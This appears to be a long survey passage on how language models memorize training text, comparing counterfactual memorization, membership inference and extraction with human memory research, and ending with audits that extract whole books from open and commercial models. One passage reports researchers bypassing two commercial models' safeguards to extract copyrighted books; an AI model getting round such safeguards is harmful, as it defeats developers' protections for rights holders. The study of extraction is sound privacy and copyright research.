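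$$\text{counterfactual}=\frac{L'_e-L_e}{L'_e},\qquad \text{contextual}=\frac{\min_jL'_j-L_e}{\min_jL'_j}$$

with negative values set to zero. Suppose the loss without the text falls to 1.0 at epoch 5 and climbs back to 1.6 by epoch 20, when the loss with the text is 0.8. The counterfactual score is then 0.5, but the contextual score is only 0.2. The contextual score can never be the higher of the two, because the minimum is never above the current value.

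Ghosh and colleagues compared the most frequent tenth of strings in their artificial languages with the least frequent tenth. Measured by a fixed loss threshold, the frequent strings were more memorized, but measured by counterfactual or contextual memorization, both groups were memorized to nearly the same extent. When the training set grew from 16 to 1,024 strings, more strings fell below the loss threshold, while counterfactual and contextual memorization decreased.

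In the experiment on three individual strings, Ghosh and colleagues withheld every copy of the string they were testing, so leftover copies cannot explain why frequent strings did not score higher there. The remaining explanation is that frequent strings share grammar rules with the rest of the data. The pattern may be weaker in natural text, where a passage can appear many times and still resemble little else.

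### Strong membership inference

A tester who can train reference models can also use them for membership inference. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each trained on a random half of a collection of web documents. For a document $x$, the tester collects the losses of the reference models that trained with it and of those that trained without it, and fits a probability distribution to each group. If the model under test has loss $\ell$ on the document, its score is

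$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{with}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{without}}(\ell)}$$

A high ratio suggests that the document was in the training data. Counterfactual memorization measures the difference between the averages of the two groups. The ratio also accounts for how much the loss varies within each group, so a small but consistent difference can be stronger evidence than a large, erratic one.

The models trained once on each document, with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for choosing the size of a training set. The probability that a random document from the training set scored above a random document left out of it was at most 0.70. For the largest model it was 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. If the losses in both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, a value of 0.70 would mean that their averages were only about three quarters of a standard deviation apart.

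Detection improved with model size when Hayes and colleagues held the training set at 8.3 million documents, but not consistently when the training set grew with the model. Repetition had a large effect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the detection score was 0.74 after two passes through half the data, compared with 0.62 after one pass through all of it.

The documents that the test identified with the most confidence tended to be longer than the others. They also contained more words that appear in few other documents and more tokens outside the model's vocabulary. Longer documents may be easier to identify because the average loss over many tokens varies less by chance.

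### Variation between training runs

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether a document exposed in one model would be exposed in another trained on the same data. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on about 500,000 documents, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the batches. They used the same reference models throughout.

Overall success hardly changed. The probability that a member outscored a non-member averaged 0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The decisions about individual documents were much less stable. If a share $\theta$ of the runs leads the test to call a document a member, two random runs disagree about it with probability

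$$2\theta(1-\theta)$$

At a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions for 18.4% of the training documents were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that between about 41% and 59% of runs gave a positive result. For 39.8% of the documents, the probability that two runs disagreed was at least 0.4, meaning that roughly 28% to 72% of runs gave a positive result.

Batch order is a plausible cause, because a document that comes late in one run may come early in another. In a separate test of a 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues found that documents from late in training were easier to detect. A counterfactual score averages over many runs, so it describes how much models trained a given way tend to memorize a text, but doesn't establish that a particular released model has memorized it.

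A successful membership test is also weak evidence that a document can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents with the highest membership scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were in its training data. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each document and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.7%, or one success in 150 attempts. For most documents, it was below $10^{-43}$.

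The two tests showed no correlation. But this small model trained only once on each document, and almost nothing in the sample was extractable, so there was little for the membership scores to predict. A fuller comparison would use a model that can reproduce many of its training texts, and would check how those texts rank in the membership test.

### Four languages

Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, compared three measures on 10,000 medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian. They fine-tuned text generators to measure extraction and classifiers for the other two measures.

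| | English | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct extractions with five-word prompts | under 1,000 | over 6,000 | about 1,200 | over 8,000 |
| Upper range of counterfactual scores | 0.08–0.10 | over 95% below 0.02 | a few above 0.15 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Accuracy of membership inference (chance is 0.50) | 0.59 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51–0.54 |

Italian ranks highest on extraction, French has the highest individual counterfactual scores, and English ranks highest on membership inference. Mishra and colleagues attribute these differences to features of the languages, such as redundancy and the number of word forms. The experiment cannot establish this, because each language had its own pretrained models. The classifiers also learned to sort sentences by length, so their counterfactual scores measure memorization of a length label rather than of the wording.

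### The effect of each kind of rarity

A simple identity explains how a property can have opposite effects on two measures:

$$\text{performance with the text}=\text{performance without it}+\text{counterfactual memorization}$$

Extraction depends on how well a model performs on a text after training on it, which equals its performance without that training plus counterfactual memorization. Suppose that unusual wording lowers performance without the text by 0.20 and raises counterfactual memorization by 0.15. Performance with the text then falls by 0.05, so the model is less able to reproduce the unusual text than one with ordinary wording, even though it has memorized more about it.

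The table gives the effect of each kind of rarity. The counterfactual column assumes that the experimenter withholds one copy of the text.

| Kind of rarity | Extraction | Counterfactual memorization | Strong membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies | Lower | Higher | Little difference on average |
| Rare words | Lower, among texts with few copies | Higher | Higher |
| Unlikeness to other training texts | Probably lower | Higher | Higher for images, probably for text |
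| High surprise to a model trained without the text | Usually lower | Higher up to a point, then lower | Not tested directly |

#### Few copies

The surveys and the experiments with planted texts both support the extraction entry. The counterfactual entry reverses if the experimenter withholds all copies of a text together, as in Hubble. For membership inference, Hayes and colleagues trained models on web text with and without duplicates and got almost the same result, 0.683 and 0.680. Their filter removed only about 4% of the documents, so this comparison is little evidence about heavily copied ones.

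#### Rare words

The extraction entry comes from Prashanth and colleagues' regression, in which rare tokens hindered recollection. A rare token starts with a low probability, which makes it hard to reproduce but also leaves more room for improvement, and this raises the counterfactual score.

#### Unlikeness to other training texts

The effect of rarity on extraction is the least certain entry. A text without near-duplicates isn't reinforced by partial copies, but it should also face less interference. Whether rarity makes extraction easier or harder may therefore depend on whether the similar texts continue in the same way.

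#### High surprise

Varied text is generally harder to reproduce exactly, although there were exceptions in the experiments with random strings. As text becomes more surprising, counterfactual memorization first rises, because more of the text is unpredictable to a model that hasn't trained on it, and then falls when the model can't learn the text even by training on it.

### Removing the most exposed examples

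How much a text differs from the rest of the training data can change even when the text stays the same, because the other data can change. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. They trained 200,000 classifiers on random halves of the set, found the 5,000 images most exposed to membership inference, removed them and trained new models on the rest.

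At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the test originally detected 1.5% of all members. Among the 45,000 images that remained, the rate had been only 0.1%, so Carlini and colleagues expected about the same rate after the removal. The actual rate was 0.6%, which means many images that had been safe were now exposed.

They ruled out several explanations:

- Noise in the scores: two independent sets of 100,000 models gave scores with a correlation of 0.9998.
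- A smaller training set: removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, had almost no effect on the test.
- Duplicates: the effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate images.
- Freed capacity: adding 5,000 randomly labelled images from another dataset, which should have used up any freed capacity, did not protect the remaining images.

The effect came mostly from removing similar images. Carlini and colleagues selected ten images that had no duplicates and whose exposure had risen sharply. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the accuracy of the membership test on these ten from 71% to 90%. Removing only the 25 images with the most influence on each one raised it to about 82%. For ten random images, removing the 25 most influential raised it only from 67% to 71%. The influential images had helped models predict similar images they had not trained on, so training on an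 image made more difference once the influential ones were removed.

These results are for image classifiers, but *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing some people's personal information from a language model's training data can also lead the model to memorize other people's. Adding personal information can also increase extraction of the personal information already in the data, by up to about 7.5 times in the paper's experiments.

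Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text containing email addresses that each occurred once. Some addresses became extractable only after further training on other text. They collected 177 such cases, deleted text with matching names from the further training data and repeated that stage. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable. Overlapping text made an address easier to extract here, whereas in the image experiments similar examples made one another harder to detect by membership inference.

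## Experiments on human memory: distinctiveness and recency

The results of human memory experiments also depend on the test. People usually recognize rare words better than common ones, but often recall common words better. In a recognition test, they decide whether an item was in the material they studied. In free recall, they list everything they can remember from the material, and in cued recall, they get part of it, such as one word of a pair, and supply the rest. Several findings from these tests resemble findings about language models, but the causes are often different.

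### The isolation effect

People remember an item better when it differs from the other items in a list and those items are alike. *An Analysis Of The Processes In The Trace Field* (Köhler and von Restorff, 1933) reported the experiments that made this effect famous. Von Restorff showed people lists of eight pairs. Four pairs in each list were of one kind, such as nonsense syllables, and the other four were each of a different kind, such as numbers or colours. People recalled 43% of the pairs that shared a kind and 75% of the others. When six pairs were of one kind and two were odd ones, people recalled 25% of the six and 87% of the two.

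The obvious explanation is that an odd item attracts attention. Von Restorff tested this by putting the odd item second or third in a list of ten, before anyone could know it was odd. She also used a list of ten different kinds of item, including a button, a photograph and a punctuation mark. A syllable in that list differs from every other item, just as it does in a list with nine numbers.

Fifteen people recalled 70% of the items that differed in kind from an otherwise similar list, 40% of the syllables and numbers in a list where every item was different, and 22% of the items of the same kind. An item was therefore recalled best when it differed from the others and the others resembled one another. The evidence is thin, since the first two figures are only 21 of 30 and 12 of 30. Everyone also studied the all-different list first, so practice may have improved their recall of the other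 lists.

*Zeigarnik and von Restorff* (MacLeod, 2020) says later psychologists explained the von Restorff effect by salience: the odd item stands out during study and gets more attention. Reed Hunt revisited the original experiments in 1995 and argued against this explanation. An odd item in second place can't stand out when a person first sees it, yet people still recall it better. Later experiments found the same for an odd item in first place. In Hunt's account, distinctiveness helps people tell the item apart from the others when they try to remember it.

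Von Restorff put more weight on the harm to the similar items, which she thought interfered with one another. Her figures suggest that similarity hurt recall and that being the odd item helped it. People recalled similar items about 20 percentage points less often than items in the all-different list, and odd items 30 points more often.

The effect was smaller in most of her recognition tests. In one, people recognized 50% of the similar items and 68% of the odd ones. She told participants that the tests would contain new items, but they contained none, so a greater readiness to call odd items familiar could have produced the same result. Kamp, Lenhof and colleagues (2025) report in *The Von Restorff Effect in Free Recall, Recognition, and Source Memory* that researchers have rarely found the effect in recognition. In their first experiments, it appeared in recognition tests only if people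 had taken a recall test beforehand, but it appeared in three further experiments with more observations per person and a controlled test order.

### Bizarre sentences in mixed lists

*Bizarre Imagery as an Effective Memory Aid* (McDaniel and Einstein, 1986) reports five experiments in which bizarre images improved recall when people studied bizarre and common sentences together, but not when each list contained only one type. A bizarre sentence might describe a dog riding a bicycle, and a common one might describe a dog chasing it.

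McDaniel and Bugg (2008) collected similar results for many kinds of material. The table shows the share of items people recalled in two of the experiments.

| Material | List of one type | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Common sentences | 55% | 38% |
| Bizarre sentences | 52% | 62% |
| Common words | 56% | 48% |
| Rare words | 45% | 52% |

Mixing bizarre and common sentences in the same list raised recall of the bizarre ones by 10 percentage points and lowered recall of the common ones by 17. Much of the bizarre sentences' advantage therefore comes from worse recall of the common ones. Someone who tested only mixed lists might conclude that bizarre material is easier to remember in general.

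McDaniel and Bugg explain the pattern by proposing that people store both the details of each item and the order of the items, and later use the order to guide recall. An unusual item draws attention to its details and away from the order. People therefore store good order information but few details for a list of common items, and the reverse for a list of unusual items, so they can recall the two lists about equally well. In a mixed list, order information is about equally good for both types, so the extra detail makes unusual items easier to recall.

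Surprise during study seems to matter little. In *The Bizarreness Effect* (1995), McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues tried to strengthen and weaken people's surprise at bizarre sentences, but this had little effect on recall. Material studied later can matter, though. In the last of the 1986 experiments, people who had studied only bizarre sentences recalled more than people who had studied only common ones, as long as both groups then learned more material using common images. The later material made the bizarre sentences distinctive after people had already studied them.

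### Rare words

After studying a list of words, people recognize the rare words on it better than the common ones. They are also less likely to wrongly accept a rare word that was not on the list than a common one. But Popov and Reder report in *Frequency effects in recognition and recall* that people recognize very rare words (those occurring less than once per four million words) less well than moderately rare ones.

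In free recall, people remember common words better than rare ones when each list contains only one type. Rehearsal partly explains this, since participants who rehearsed aloud repeated common words more often and closer to the end of the list. But common words kept an advantage even after researchers accounted for these differences. In lists that mix common and rare words, the advantage shrinks, disappears or reverses, and a meta-analysis that Popov and Reder cite found no difference on average.

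Popov and Reder argue that the effect of a word's frequency depends mainly on whether the word itself serves as the cue. In recognition it does, and a rare word is a good cue because a person has met it in few other situations. In free recall, the person has to produce the word without that cue. Results from cued recall fit this explanation fairly well. A common word is much easier to recall as the missing half of a pair, while the frequency of the word given as the cue has little or no effect.

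*The item/order account of word frequency effects* (2021) describes another proposed explanation, that people pay more attention to the details of each word and less to the order of the list when the words are rare. Recognition depends more on details than on order, which would explain why rare words are recognized better than common ones in both kinds of list.

### Recency in lists of words

People also recall the last few items of a list better than those in the middle. Murdock (1962), in *The Serial Position Effect of Free Recall*, tested lists of 10 to 40 words. Recall was high for the first three or four words, level through the middle, and highest at the end, where the advantage covered about the last eight words. Psychologists call the advantage for the first items primacy and the advantage for the last items recency.

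One theory of the recency effect held that the last words on a list were still in a short-term store when the test began. In *Two Storage Mechanisms in Free Recall*, Glanzer and Cunitz (1966) asked people to count aloud before recalling a list. After 30 seconds of counting, the recency effect was gone, while recall of the earlier words had hardly changed. This fits the theory, since counting would displace the last words from a short-term store but leave long-term memory intact.

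The recency effect can return over longer intervals, which the short-term store theory does not predict. Bjork and Whitten (1974), in *Recency-Sensitive Retrieval Processes in Long-Term Free Recall*, put a distracting task before and after every pair of words. The task after the last pair should have emptied any short-term store before the test, yet people again recalled the last pairs best.

Primacy also depends on the test. In *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, Poltrock and MacLeod (1977) surrounded each word in ten-word lists with 15 seconds of distraction. People remembered the first words better when they freely recalled a list immediately, and in later tests of lists they had recalled, but not in an immediate recognition test.

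### Decay or interference

Psychologists have long debated whether people forget because memories decay with time or because other memories interfere with them. John McGeoch argued in *Forgetting and the Law of Disuse* (1932) that time itself doesn't cause forgetting, just as it doesn't cause rust. Iron rusts because of a chemical reaction that happens over time.

The effects of elapsed time and intervening events on forgetting are hard to separate because longer intervals usually contain more events. Waugh and Norman (1965), in *Primary Memory*, separated them by reading out digits at either one or four per second. Recall of a digit depended mainly on how many other digits followed it, and much less on how many seconds had passed. Baddeley and Hitch (1977), in *Recency Re-examined*, found a similar result over weeks when they asked rugby players to name the teams they had played against.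 The number of games played since a match predicted forgetting better than the amount of time that had passed.

These results favour interference, but they don't rule out some decay. A person's mind stays active during any interval, so no experiment on people can remove interference altogether.

### Recency as distinctiveness in time

Recency can also be a form of distinctiveness. In *A Temporal Ratio Model of Memory*, Brown, Neath and Chater (2007) proposed that people confuse two memories when the ratio of their ages is close to one. On this model, recent memories are easier to tell apart than equally spaced older ones, just as the nearest telephone poles along a road look well separated while distant ones crowd together.

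Let $T_i$ be the time since item $i$. The model defines the similarity of two memories as the ratio of the smaller age to the larger, raised to a power $c$, and an item's distinctiveness as the inverse of its total similarity to all items, including itself:

$$s_{ij}=\left(\frac{\min(T_i,T_j)}{\max(T_i,T_j)}\right)^c,\qquad D_i=\frac{1}{\sum_js_{ij}}$$

The chance of recalling an item increases with $D_i$. The table gives the result for a memory of two items studied one second apart, with $c=10$. With two items, $D$ can range from 0.5, when the items are indistinguishable, to 1.

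| Ages of the two items | Ratio | Similarity | Distinctiveness of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 seconds | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 101 and 102 seconds | 0.99 | 0.906 | 0.525 |

The gap is one second in both rows. Items 101 and 202 seconds old would be as distinct from each other as items 1 and 2 seconds old.

The same calculation can explain why recency disappears and returns. Suppose words come every 2 seconds and the test begins 2 seconds after the last one. The last two words are then 2 and 4 seconds old, a ratio of 0.50. After 30 seconds of counting, they are 32 and 34 seconds old, a ratio of 0.94. If 15 seconds of distraction follow every word, the last two words are 17 and 34 seconds old, and the ratio is 0.50 again. The first word in a list also has neighbours on only one side, so the model predicts some primacy.

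In this model, a memory can become harder to recall without decaying, because its age becomes more like the ages of neighbouring memories. Whether the model explains all recency is disputed. Davelaar and colleagues (2005) argued in *The Demise of Short-Term Memory Revisited* that recency in an immediate test and recency after repeated distraction have partly different causes. People with amnesia can show normal recency in an immediate test but reduced recency when distraction separates the items. Similar recency curves may therefore come from different mechanisms, even within the same species.

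### Spacing

Repetition helps people more if they leave time between study sessions. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught facts to more than 1,350 people, gave them a review session after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after that. For any delay before the test, final scores rose as the gap between sessions grew, then gradually fell.

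The best gap between study and review was longer when the test was further away. For a test one week after the review, it was 20% to 40% of the delay, or about 1.5 to 3 days. For a test one year later, it was 5% to 10%, or about 18 to 37 days. Recency cannot explain the benefit of spacing, because the time between the last session and the test was the same in each comparison. Proposed explanations include the effort of retrieving a half-forgotten fact and the more varied cues from studying on different occasions.

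### A human-style experiment with language models

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, gave a test designed for people to 19 models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Orhan trained each model one to three times on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, then paired each studied sentence with a new one. The model's answer was correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss.

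After a single exposure, almost all the models scored very high, even when the new sentence paraphrased the studied one or replaced one word with a synonym, such as "obligation" with "duty". In a similar experiment that Roger Shepard published in 1967, the median participant chose the right sentence in 88% of pairs, a lower score than any model got in Orhan's test.

The comparison is uneven. Orhan did about 20,000 runs with different learning rates and batch sizes to find those that gave the best memory performance, whereas Shepard's participants read the sentences without any such tuning. A program can also compare two losses exactly, while a person has to judge how familiar a sentence feels. On the other hand, Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler, which probably made his version easier.

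Recall took more exposures. Orhan gave the model the first half of a sentence and compared its greedy continuation with the second half. After one exposure, no model came close to perfect recall. After two, the best models recalled ordinary sentences very well but did little better than chance on random words or characters. After three, most models recalled ordinary sentences almost perfectly, and the best also did well on the random material.

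To measure forgetting, Orhan then trained a 6-billion-parameter model on new sentences from news articles.

| Studied three times | After about 10 further updates | After 100,000 further updates |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of ordinary sentences | Much lower | Above chance |
| Recall of random words or characters | At chance | At chance |

Recognition generally lasted much longer than recall. The model could still distinguish studied sequences of random words from new ones after it could no longer recall them, so its memory of them had weakened but not disappeared.

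Another recognition result is weaker evidence of memory for particular texts. Before training, the models assigned higher probability to ordinary sentences than to random sequences of words. After one exposure to a set of random sequences, they assigned higher probability to those sequences, partly because ordinary sentences had become less probable. Training had shifted the models towards random text in general, so this could have happened even if they had stored little about each sequence. Comparing the studied sequences with new random ones avoids this problem.

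Orhan also compared the sentences that a 7-billion-parameter model recalled perfectly after one exposure with the rest. The recalled sentences were shorter, but they had been no more or less surprising to the model beforehand. All the sentences were ordinary ones from four blogs, so how surprising they were may have varied too little to have a visible effect.

The fast drop followed by a slow decline resembles human forgetting, as Orhan points out, but any system whose memories fade at different rates will have a curve like this, whatever causes the fading. For example, if half of a set of memories halve in strength with every update and the rest halve every 1,000 updates, average strength falls to 50% within 10 updates but takes about 1,000 to reach 25%.

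### Recognition, recall and the tests used on models

Orhan's recognition test is a form of membership inference. When the pairs are random, the share of correct answers estimates the score that membership inference studies usually report. Hayes and colleagues' much stronger test scored at most 0.70 on models that had trained once on each document. Orhan's test scored far higher because its models had just finished training on a few hundred sentences, at settings chosen to make them memorize.

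The simplest membership test labels a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. This test wrongly accepts easy texts the model never trained on, much as people wrongly recognize common words they never studied. But people also miss more of the common words they did study, whereas the test usually accepts easy texts that were in the training data. To reproduce the full human advantage for rare words, the tester has to subtract the loss the model would have had on the text without training on it.

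Extraction is closest to cued recall, because the tester supplies the beginning of the text. In free recall, a person has little to cue their memory except the occasion when they studied the list. An extraction test does not require the model to identify which texts were in its training data.

People usually find recognition easier than recall, and the common explanation is that only recall involves a search of memory. Similarly, it is often possible to detect that a text was in a model's training data even when the model can't reproduce it. This is mainly because a few exposures lower the loss on the text well before they make exact reproduction likely.

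Neither recall nor recognition is easier in every case. Tulving and Thomson (1973), in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, found that people given the right cue could recall words they had failed to recognize. A model may likewise recite a widely copied licence even though a membership test cannot tell whether one particular copy was in the training data, but only because the other copies teach it the same text. The human result shows that a cue works best if it was present during study. Xu and colleagues' results on book passages may be a parallel, since their models reproduced far more when the prompt came from the start of the passage.

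### Odd items and unusual texts

The isolation effect is clearest in free recall and weaker or absent in many recognition experiments. The pattern is nearly reversed in language models, where being unlike other training texts raises a text's counterfactual memorization and probably makes it easier to identify as training data, but probably makes it harder to extract. The isolation effect is therefore not a good reason to expect a model to recite its most unusual training texts.

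The difference in cues may explain much of this. When a person searches their memory of a list, an odd item is easier to find because it has few competitors. An extraction prompt already identifies the text, which removes most of the need to search. Consistent with this, psychologists have generally found that bizarre images help free recall but not cued recall. Exact extraction also puts unusual wording at a disadvantage that it did not have in von Restorff's tests, because she accepted syllables with small errors.

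Similar items can make each other easier or harder to remember, depending on what they share. Von Restorff's syllables were alike in kind but differed in content. The closest equivalent in training data would be texts that begin alike and continue differently, which interference theory predicts will weaken one another. Near-duplicates share most of their content, so they act as partial copies. MacLeod describes a recent theory of the isolation effect in which cues for similar items are "overloaded" because each leads to too many items. A prompt with many possible continuations is a reasonable parallel to an overloaded cue.

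There is no direct evidence of the same effect in models. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added more examples of the same kind to a fine-tuning set, models ranked the existing codes higher, perhaps because they had learned the task better, whereas people in a memory experiment learn the task from the instructions. A fairer test would plant the same text in two training runs and surround it with similar texts in one and varied texts in the other, keeping the number of texts and their positions the same.

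The strongest similarity between human memory and model memorization is that an item's distinctiveness depends on the other material. How well people recall a sentence depends on the rest of the list, and in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, removing some training images changed how exposed others were.

The results on rare words are less similar for people and language models than they appear. Documents with rare words are easier to identify by membership inference, and rare tokens make texts with few copies harder to extract. Similarly, people recognize rare words better but recall them worse. The very rarest words are an exception for people, and the most difficult texts are an exception for counterfactual memorization. However, people recall rare words worse mainly in lists of only rare words. They show no reliable difference in lists that mix rare and common words, as a training set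 does. The theory that people lose track of the list's order also doesn't obviously apply to a shuffled training set, because an extraction prompt does not depend on which text came before.

### Recency in people and in training

A saved checkpoint gives the same probabilities after a year as on the day it was saved. Because time alone does not make a trained model forget, any comparison with human recency has to count training updates instead of seconds. Interference from later updates is the closest parallel to interference in people. Weight decay is closer to the decay theory, but it works per update, and developers can change its strength or turn it off. Researchers can separate the two causes much more cleanly in a model than in a person.

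Weight decay and the temporal-ratio model make different predictions. With a constant learning rate and the settings used earlier, the effect of an update halves about every 23,000 updates. A text seen 1,000 updates ago then keeps about 3% more of its effect than one seen 2,000 updates ago, and the same is true of texts seen 101,000 and 102,000 updates ago. In the ratio model, the recent pair would be much easier to tell apart than the old pair.

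Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results fit the ratio model better, since early training stages were harder to tell apart in the language model's activations than later ones. But forgetting that is fast at first and then slows would produce the same pattern, and they trained the language model on each stage as a separate block. The ratio model also describes how people choose among memories by their age, which an extraction prompt doesn't require a language model to do.

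People recall the last item of a list best, but a language model may best memorize text that comes well before the end of training, because developers lower the learning rate toward the end. The timed Hubble runs also showed nothing like primacy, since the final model had not memorized texts planted only in the first quarter of training. People can rehearse the first words of a list while they study the rest, whereas a model is trained on a text again only if the training data contain another copy.

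### Spaced copies

The human spacing effect might suggest that a model will memorize a text better if its copies are spread through training. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that each copy closes half the gap between the current strength of a memory and full strength, which is 1. Two copies in a row bring it to 0.5 and then to 0.75. If the memory instead falls to a fraction $g$ of its strength between the copies, its strength after the second is

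$$0.5g+\frac{1-0.5g}{2}=0.5+0.25g$$

For $g=0.4$ this is 0.6. The model learned more from the second copy than it would have without the gap, because it had more to relearn, but not enough to make up for what it had forgotten. If both memories then fade at the same rate, the spaced one stays weaker. Spacing would give a human-style benefit only if relearning after a gap also made the memory slower to fade or easier to cue.

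Hubble can't separate the effect of spacing from that of recency, because the copies concentrated in the last quarter of training were also more recent, on average, than those spread over the whole run. A direct test would keep the number of copies and the position of the last one fixed, vary only the gaps between copies, and measure memorization after several amounts of further training. It would also need a constant learning rate, because otherwise moving a copy would change how much the model learns from it.

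### Recency within a prompt

Studies of "recency" in language models often concern the order of information in a prompt, which is different from how recently the model was trained on a text. Processing a prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the information is gone once the prompt is removed. What the model learned from a training text remains in the parameters and can affect its answer to any later prompt.

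The best-known example is *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered correctly 75.8% of the time when that document came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it was last. The curve resembles Murdock's, but the model still had access to every document when it answered, while Murdock's participants could no longer see the words.

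In *Aspects of Human Memory and Large Language Models* (2023), Romuald Janik also found primacy and recency effects within prompts. Janik argued that models learn these patterns from human writing and that the network's design does not automatically produce them. If so, the resemblance to people would be weak evidence that the two kinds of memory work alike.

In the training experiments, later texts weakened the memory of earlier ones, but within a prompt, earlier information can interfere with later information. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models prompts that repeatedly changed the values of the same items and asked only for the latest values. Accuracy fell as the number of earlier values grew, and models often answered with a value that the prompt had since replaced.

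## Testing deployed and open models for memorized text

Copy count, rarity and training order predict what models tend to memorize. An auditor must find out what one particular model has memorized, usually from a tiny sample of its training data, so the result depends heavily on which texts the sample contains.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and calculate the probability the model assigns to any passage. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used as training data. They chose half of the books at random. The rest included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

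They cut each book into overlapping 100-token passages, starting a new one every 10 characters, and used the first 50 tokens of each as the prompt. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one 50-token continuation that the model would generate with at least a chosen probability.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly drawn Books3 passages, but it had memorized almost all of a few books, including George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with that of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit.

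| Model | *Harry Potter*, threshold 1% | *Harry Potter*, threshold 50% | *Sandman Slim*, threshold 1% | *Sandman Slim*, threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books. The two Llama models are similar in size, yet their coverage of *Harry Potter* differs by a factor of 3.6 at the lower threshold and almost 10 at the higher one.

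Every prompt used to measure coverage supplies 50 tokens of the true text, so high coverage doesn't prove that a model can reproduce a book on its own. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

The most likely reason for the difference between books is the number of full and partial copies on the web. In the Hubble experiments, the number of copies mattered much more than popularity. An auditor looking for the worst cases should therefore start with books that have many copies online.

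### Books from commercial models

Developers of commercial models usually keep the parameters secret and add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States, and mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well.

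The researchers gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. Two models complied with the first request, while the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The score is the share of the book's words that the output contained in the right order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

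| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest nearly exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments extracted 10% of a book or less. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words. The researchers could not extract one of the 13 books, *The Duchess War*, from any model. They also could not extract their control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

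The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and usually report the most successful run. GPT-4.1, for example, scored so low because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and that refusal doesn't show how much it had memorized. A more intensive procedure that also started from later chapters extracted more.

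### Memorized but too improbable to extract

In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%. They checked this threshold on books published after the Llama models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, every passage had a probability below $10^{-15}$, even with prompts of 800 tokens. The threshold was therefore more than a trillion times higher than the probability of any of these passages, so it must have missed a great deal of memorized text.

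In 2026, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each book, using the same kind of matched comparison they had used on Wikipedia. They paired four books from Books3 with recent books by the same authors. In two of the pairs, both books came from the same series, so they shared characters and plot elements. The threshold was the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to any 50-token continuation in the recent book. Before computing it, they removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the recent book paired with *The Hunger Games*.

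The resulting thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. If a model produces a continuation with a small probability $p$, it needs about $3/p$ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing at least one exact copy. The table converts some probabilities into averages per token and numbers of attempts.

| Probability of the 50-token continuation | Average per token | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
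| 0.001 | 0.87 | 3,000 |
| 0.00003 | 0.81 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-21}$ | 0.38 | $3\times10^{21}$ |
| $10^{-27}$ | 0.29 | $3\times10^{27}$ |

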